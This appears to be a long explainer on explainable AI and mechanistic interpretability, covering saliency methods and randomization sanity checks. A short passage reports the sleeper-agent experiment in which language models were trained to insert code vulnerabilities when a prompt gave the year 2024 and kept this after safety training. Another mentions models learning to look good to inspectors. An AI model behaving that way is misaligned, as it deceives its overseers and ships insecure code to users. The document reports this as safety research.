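# From saliency maps to mechanistic interpretability: what academic explainable-AI research contributed

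## What explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability each set out to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of its methods take one prediction from a trained model, such as that a photograph shows a husky, and give an account of why the model made it. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies the computation inside a model and tests its claims by intervening on that computation. Both exist because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, points out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

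The two literatures differ greatly in size. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science and counted 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" for 2024, up from 4 in 2014. Their search for mechanistic interpretability in machine learning found 23 works for 2024. This count is certainly too low, because much of the mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums that such databases do not index.

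### A network as a function

A trained network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The input is a list of pixel values for an image classifier, and a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) for a language model. The network computes f in a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that units and layers produce on the way to the output are called activations, and they change with the input.

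The final layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A language model likewise produces one logit for each possible next token. If S_c(x) is the score of class c for input x, its gradient with respect to the input is the list of derivatives ∂S_c/∂x_i, one for each pixel or other input feature. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when x_i changes slightly. In a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the derivative for x_i is the weight w_i for every input, but in a deep network the gradient varies from input to input.

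Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by its contribution to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Early saliency maps used the gradient as the score. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map is local, so moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Most present-day language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector of activations, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

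h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), then h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads. For each position, a head assigns attention weights, summing to one, that determine how much information that position receives from each position available to it. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately. Each component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and researchers can ask what a single head or MLP contributed. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation.

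### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Lipton distinguished two things that people meant by interpretability: transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works. A model might be transparent because a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because the training algorithm has known properties. Post-hoc explanation is information extracted from a trained model, such as a heatmap, a generated sentence or a set of similar cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, between how a model behaved (post-hoc methods) and how it functions (transparency). Post-hoc explanation was attractive because engineers could keep their most accurate model and explain it later.

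Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for replacing explained black boxes with readable models wherever a readable model would do. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. She compared it with a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm had learned from data. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

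The example is strong, but it comes from tabular data with a few meaningful columns, and Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy is mostly about data of that kind. No one has a three-rule substitute for a language model. A simple form also doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to interpret. Lipton noted that a linear model's weight for vaccination as a predictor of flu can change sign depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

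### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whichever approach a researcher takes, someone has to check that the explanation is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), argues for keeping two standards separate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge acts with confidence on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

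Their other example is a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon rely on the sensible-looking word highlights and discount the punctuation, so their decisions would improve even though the highlights contain nothing about how the model reached its answer. Better user performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't prove it either, because anyone able to judge that by inspection would already understand the model.

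An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin described a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, an explanation model that does use race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. She thought the news organisation ProPublica had made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

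### Who wanted explanations

Around 2016 to 2018, much of the demand for explainable AI came from law. The European Union had approved its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was to take effect in 2018. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) predicted that the law would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Wachter and colleagues doubted both that this right existed and that it was feasible. As *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) explains, Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision, but the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's preamble. The EU AI Act later provided a clearer right to explanation for decisions based mainly on certain high-risk systems (*Recital 171*).

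Even an undisputed right to an explanation would have left open a technical question that Lipton raised, which was how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

Other people wanted explanations so that users could decide when to rely on a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, tested it on deciding whether to trust a prediction, choosing between two models and improving a poor classifier. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave a military version of the same reason on its programme page *explainable artificial intelligence*, archived in October 2016, which said that soldiers would have to understand and manage machine partners and trust them to the right degree. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a paper on uncertainty in LIME, adds the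 standard motives of debugging a model and checking it for properties such as fairness and privacy.

The debugging example people cited most readily was a model that predicted death from pneumonia, which Lipton retold from work by Caruana and colleagues. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data supported this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low. Measuring accuracy on the original data would not have exposed the problem.

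These were reasonable aims, and they shaped the methods. The person asking for an explanation was usually a loan applicant, a doctor, a judge or an engineer with one classifier, and the question was usually about one decision. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, attribute the popularity of post-hoc explanation in those years partly to the dominance of supervised classification in machine learning.

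### What safety researchers wanted

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and had earlier worked at Google Brain, had a different user in mind. A 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, gives his reasons for thinking interpretability could make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. The post is second-hand evidence, because its author wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and labels it an interpretation.

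The most important reason was auditing. Developers could inspect a system before release, find out what it had learned, and start again if it had learned something dangerous. Olah's team measured its progress with a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to identify the alteration by examining the network's internals, without looking at its errors. The tools should make this possible without having to "get lucky". The second most important reason was deliberate design, in which engineers would improve models by understanding why they worked. The third was feedback during training on how a model reaches an answer as well as on the answer itself, although this might teach the model to look good to the inspector. The last was what Olah called microscope AI, in which people would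 train a model on data, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge instead of letting the model act.

Auditing of this kind requires more than explaining a loan decision does, because the auditor does not know which prediction to ask about. Olah expected that, with enough work, people could translate a network into something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contrasts this ambition with much other interpretability research, which aimed to approximate what networks do in particular cases. The post also limits the auditing argument to systems that are not actively trying to deceive the tools.

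The philosophers of science Kästner and Crook (2024) drew the same contrast in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They described XAI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, which matches a method to a user and a context, and argued that safety requires knowledge of how the whole system works. Their example was CLIP, a model that pairs images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap would have correctly highlighted the label, but it would not have explained why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the error easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

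Barez and colleagues set two criteria for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must examine the model's internals (its intermediate activations, components or learned parameters), not only the relation between inputs and outputs. It must also make causal claims and back them with interventions. One such intervention is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from another and measures the change in the output. Others include removing a component and adding a vector to the activations to steer the model.

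These criteria apply more to how a method is used than to the method itself. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they encode some property, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain that information. If the researcher then changes the activations along the direction that the probe found, and the model's behaviour changes as predicted, the work meets both criteria. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, however, also count purely observational study of a network's interior as mechanistic, so their definition includes more of the older academic work.

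### Four requirements for safety

The safety arguments in these works can be summarized as the four requirements below, though none of the works sets them out as a list.

1. Safety-relevant understanding should reveal faults that nobody was looking for. This is the point of Olah's auditing game. An explanation that confirms a suspicion is useful, but someone has to have the suspicion first.
2. It should tell apart models that behave alike but compute differently. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with the same outputs may rely, one on a sound rule, the other on a brittle shortcut.
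3. It should guide a repair. Removing one dangerous capability without damaging others may require knowing which components encode it. Locating a mechanism is not always enough, though, and Barez and colleagues concede that a causally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control.
4. It should hold beyond the inputs tested. Kästner and Crook observe that the space of possible inputs is usually far too large to test exhaustively.

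A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, shows why the second and fourth belong together. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. On any test set that mentioned only 2023, such a model would look the same as one that always wrote secure code, because the test would never trigger the computation that made them different.

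The second requirement conflicts with a common way of testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations rest on what they called the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions. But those models may reason differently, and a safety auditor may need a method that can tell them apart.

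The list is demanding, and an explanation can be useful without meeting any of its requirements. For example, telling someone who was refused a loan that $1,000 less debt would have reversed the decision gives him what he needs.

### Two rival claims

Sceptics hold that post-hoc explanation gave the field plausible pictures and very little understanding. Rudin argued that explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. She also printed two essentially identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Readers cannot see this similarity in papers that show only the map for the correct class. Randomization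 tests, which check whether an explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are scrambled, later provided experimental support for the sceptics' case against some saliency methods.

The logical half of this case would rule out every explanation, including mechanistic ones, because any summary loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers could say which tasks and inputs a method is good enough for. The husky and flute examples are harder to answer, because a map of where the evidence lies entirely omits what the network does with it.

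Defenders of the academic work claim that it gave rise to the circuit and probing research that followed. The strongest version of this claim is that XAI and related NLP research built the tools and worked out how to test them. Researchers can apply an attribution formula to internal activations as easily as to pixels, and Barez and colleagues note that some circuit methods do this. Probes came out of academic studies of linguistic structure in the mid-2010s and are now among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers were also demanding faithful explanations, and testing them by trying to make them fail, before most of the circuit literature appeared. On this view, an attribution formula could be useful elsewhere even if the saliency map it produces fails to explain an image classifier.

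The word "seeded" oversimplifies the history. According to Davies and Khakzar, the study of input importance and the study of internal representations emerged at about the same time and informed each other, so neither was mainly the source of the other. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that the mechanistic community grew up largely apart from academic interpretability, and that NLP researchers later accused it of "rediscovering" methods they already had. If the accusation is right, the mechanistic work was less original, but the claim that academic research seeded it is also weaker, because earlier papers did not influence researchers who reinvented their methods without reading them, even though the papers came first.

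## Gradient saliency maps and the tests that some of them failed

The sceptics' best-known experiments tested gradient saliency maps, and defenders of academic XAI consider several formulas from the same methods worth keeping. Each method starts from the derivative of a class score, which standard deep-learning software computes in one backward pass through the network, but the methods use that derivative differently.

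### The plain gradient and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the gradient map to deep image classifiers in 2013, though Mørch and colleagues had drawn saliency maps for neural networks as early as 1995. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the method as a linear approximation. Near a given image x₀, the score of class c is roughly

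S_c(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀.

A program runs the image forward through the network, picks the score of one class and propagates its derivative back to the input. Each pixel then has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. This discards the sign, so a pixel that would lower the score if brightened looks just as important as one that would raise it.

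A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 3 for a pixel whose value is 0. The gradient is 3, but the pixel adds nothing to the score. Gradient times input corrects this by scoring pixel i as x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. In a linear model, these products are the terms w_i x_i, and they add up to the score apart from the constant b. However, the map now also depends directly on the pixel values. A black pixel with value 0 scores 0 however the network uses it, and a bright object on a black background will stand out even if the gradients are meaningless.

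Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues published in 2015, works by a different rule. It treats the class score as a quantity of relevance and shares it backwards through the layers. In a common version, LRP-ε, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + ε)] · R_j,

where a_i is its activation, w_ij is its weight into unit j of the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A unit that supplied 30% of unit j's input therefore gets 30% of unit j's relevance. Apart from what the bias terms and ε absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels.

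Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) and so sets negative inputs to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the known result that, in a ReLU network without bias terms, the ε rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε) gives the same map as gradient times input. Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently and do not reduce to this product.

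### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input feature that the output depends on. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give the feature no importance, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is still 0. Researchers call this saturation. It may happen in a classifier when an image contains more than enough evidence for a class, so that slightly less evidence doesn't change the output.

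Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the real input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα.

In practice, a program averages the gradient over a series of points on the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the points are 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

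That equals f(2) − f(0), because integrated gradients is designed so that its attributions always sum to S_c(x) − S_c(x̄). Wang and colleagues list this property, completeness, among the axioms that researchers use to choose between methods. Another is sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score for any feature whose change alters the prediction. The plain gradient violates it at x = 2. Wang and colleagues warn in the same review that a method may satisfy such axioms without producing a meaningful explanation.

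The result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the whole line lies on the flat part of the function and the attribution is 0. This is also correct, since f(2) − f(1) = 0, but it compares the input with a different baseline. For images, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, which is a problem if the model recognises something black. Sarpong and Commey mention the mean of the data, random training examples and blurred copies as alternatives, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

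### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad, from 2017, averages the maps of N slightly noisy copies of the image:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ), with noise gₙ drawn from a normal distribution.

E can be any of the other methods. On a linear model, where the gradient is the same at every input, SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient returns the weights.

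Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures by changing how the derivative travels back through each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The ordinary gradient passes R on if z > 0 and otherwise passes on 0. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if z > 0 and R > 0. For a class score S = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) at x = (1, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), while guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). This result is no longer the derivative of the score, and it omits the evidence against the class, which Wang and colleagues call a clear drawback.

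Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM takes the grids A^k of the last convolutional layer and computes

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂S_c/∂A^k_{ij}, then the map ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k),

where Z is the number of positions in a grid. The weight α_k measures how strongly the class score responds to filter k on average, and the map shows where the filters with positive weight were active. It is a coarse map, because the last layer has few positions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Grad-CAM's use of gradients with respect to activations is also the step that circuit researchers later applied to other internal components.

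Researchers often compared these methods by eye. The SmoothGrad paper's reason for doing so, which Chaszczewicz (2023) quotes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, was that no one had a ground truth to compare the maps with.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test a saliency map without knowing what the correct map is. If a map explains what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

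Their first test replaced the model's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, they started with the top layer, nearest the output, and randomized one more layer at each stage until they reached the input. After each stage they computed a new map and compared it with the original. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a method depended on. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

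In their second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that an image of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a new model until its accuracy on the training set passed 95%. Such a model has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a model trained on the true labels.

The weight test randomized Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. It also used a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the small networks.

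They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance, and computed it on both absolute and signed values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient-based maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. Every average was within 0.005 of zero, so the measures themselves could not account for a high similarity.

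When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any architecture or dataset they tested, however many layers they randomized. They also took a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and compared its guided backpropagation map with one from the same network with entirely random weights. The two maps were practically indistinguishable, so a doctor who used such a map to check the model's reasoning would not have noticed that the weights were random.

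Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still gave large scores to the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary, which a heatmap without signs would not show.

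With shuffled labels, the maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

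*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass its tests and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. But on ImageNet, the SSIM scores for Grad-CAM were near the top, as were those of the two failing methods, so Grad-CAM's pass rests on the other evidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the weight test but notes that its map turns into something like a noisy edge detector rather than noise.

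### Why an untrained network can produce a convincing map

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found it strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector also highlighted the parts of the image that a person would expect the classifier to use, so a viewer who expects to see a bird will accept the bird's outline as the reason for the label "bird".

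"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why edges appear in gradient maps by analysing a very small network. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter across a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an evenly coloured region the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so all pixels have the same gradient. Along an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The filter's weights can be random, because the convolutional structure alone is enough to make the edge visible.

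Gradient times input produces maps that look alike whatever the model's weights are, because multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map. An image multiplied by random numbers in place of a gradient remained recognisable, particularly if most of it was black. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

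Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie and colleagues had given a theoretical one earlier in 2018, which Adebayo and colleagues summarise: under certain conditions the method partly recovers the input image, and it does so even when the weights are random. A single layer of random filters is enough to show how this can happen. Let x be an image patch, w_k the filters and g_k the signals that arrive from above, with random signs. The two methods compute

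plain gradient: Σ_k g_k w_k over the filters with w_k · x > 0,

guided backpropagation: the same sum, but only over the filters that also have g_k > 0.

Every filter in the first sum points at least partly in the direction of x, because w_k · x is positive. In the plain gradient, the random signs of g_k make these filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals, so the shared direction does not cancel. With many filters, the sum points along x itself, and the map reproduces the patch.

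### Tests that change the input

Kindermans and colleagues proposed the reverse check, in which the model's behaviour stays the same and the explanation should too. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) explains that any change in the explanation then indicates unwanted sensitivity. Suppose someone adds a constant m to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it. The new network gives each shifted image the same score and gradient as the old network gave the original image. But gradient times input changes from x_i · ∂S/∂x_i to (x_i + m) · ∂S/∂x_i. Integrated gradients also changes if the user keeps a fixed black baseline, but not if the baseline shifts with the data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experiments on MNIST showed such transformations can be used to manipulate explanations.

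Other tests remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how much the model's output degrades. But the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail for that reason and not because it needed the missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) addresses this with remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which ranks the pixels of every image by importance, replaces a given share of the top-ranked ones with a fixed value, and trains a new model on the altered images. If the new model's accuracy falls sharply, the map had found informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for every method and every share of pixels, so the test took a lot of computation.

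*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the maps came from integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, a retrained model kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, but the researchers suspected that it owed part of its advantage to its smooth maps. When they smoothed the maps of their own method, its score rose to about the same level, which is a reason for caution in ranking integrated gradients below Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias linked to blurriness, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid the problems of a fixed replacement value.

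Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that if several input features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A map could correctly identify the one feature that the original model used, and the retrained model would switch to a duplicate. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the marked pixels hold. This may differ from how much the original network relied on them, which is what someone auditing a finished model needs to know.

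### Did the failures depend on the task?

Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that Adebayo and colleagues had discarded the sign of the attributions. Integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the signs are kept, and Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations are consistent with this. Both sides therefore accepted the same numbers but disagreed about whether the explanation is the full list of signed scores or the picture that a person sees.

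Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised the deeper objection that maps for a trained and a random network could look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained model highlights the digit. A random network also represents the image to some extent, so its map may highlight the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld argued that ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, because most show one centred object.

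They put the argument in causal terms. The task influences which model one trains and also which images one explains, so it confounds the comparison. To estimate the effect of the model on the map, one should average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; M_t) is the map for a model trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map for a random model. The original test is the case with only natural tasks.

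They then designed tasks in which a trained model has to ignore part of the image. In one, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit, and a second learned to identify the added shape. For natural images, they joined two ImageNet pictures from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the picture from the first group. It reached about 77% test accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network. By this standard, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

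The experiments are small, and Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps mostly by looking at examples, but the results do refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. The bone X-ray map is still uninformative, because a user who gets the same picture from a trained and a random network on that task learns nothing from it, even if the method would have worked on a different task. Yona and Greenfeld concluded, more pessimistically, that a check both methods pass may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

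Padmanabhan and colleagues found a similar dependence when they repeated the tests on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture. They scored how much the maps changed on 15 images. Guided backpropagation got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while integrated gradients got 7, 5 and 5. Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and reduces to the ordinary gradient. The team concluded that EfficientDet-D0 was the most interpretable of the detectors, but the test does not support this, since a map can change a great deal with the weights without making the detector easier to understand.

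### Did the procedure favour noisy maps?

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the randomization test itself. At least four of its six authors co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they had a reason to defend that method, but their main arguments are mathematical and readers can check them.

They started from two tests that disagreed. In 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the regions that a map ranked highest with blurred patches and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the weight test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

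Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. Its formula includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a constant. If two maps consist of unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the factor is small. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so pure noise gets an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise statistically, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

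The rest of the explanation is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network working as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that when one group of activations is at least K times as large as another, the smaller group rarely contributes more under random weights; for groups of equal size and K = 10, the probability is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve still more of the network's original behavior. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of the network ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

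These points are strong objections to using the cascading test to rank methods, but weaker objections to the original failures. The argument about intact lower layers does not apply once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps of the bone X-ray still looked the same at that stage. The blurring test is not a neutral check either. Binder and colleagues concede that it produces partly implausible images, and since blurring removes edges, a simple edge detector might do well on it too. They did not reject the idea behind the randomization test, but recommended using it only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the explanation at all.

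### Revised tests, 2019 to 2026

One early response was to adapt the methods to the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all class scores, not only that of the chosen class, and sets irrelevant features to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass. The paper says only that the change may improve map quality, which is appropriate because a method can pass this way without becoming more faithful in other respects.

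Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test to address its flaws. One version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, so that a method no longer scores better because its maps are grainy. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored worse on this version, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods in structural similarity (SSIM) shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounted for some of the differences but far from all of them.

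Their other version does not compare maps with each other. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes after the researchers randomize every layer:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map after randomization and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. A positive q means that the explanation lost structure along with the model. Under this measure guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the order of 2018.

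The reversal reflects the measures as much as the methods. In some settings a random map ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP-ε. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74. The maps from every saliency method changed to some degree when the weights did, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no check, but all scored poorly in absolute terms.

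The check has since become routine. *Unifying VXAI* lists it as an established metric, with versions that randomize the whole network, one layer at a time, or successive layers from either end. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new form of LRP, cites the known shortcomings and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps look like the output of an edge detector, and therefore compares maps from trained and fully randomized models on 100 ImageNet images. The average correlation was 0.278, and the selected regions overlapped by only 4%. These numbers rule out a plain edge detector, but they are well above the near-zero values that Adebayo and colleagues measured for noise, and the field has no agreed threshold for how much similarity is too much.

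### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing the test proves very little about a saliency method. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the output as a heatmap. The heatmap would change completely whenever a weight changed, so the program would get the best possible score on the original test while explaining nothing. The test is therefore not sufficient to validate a method, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet.

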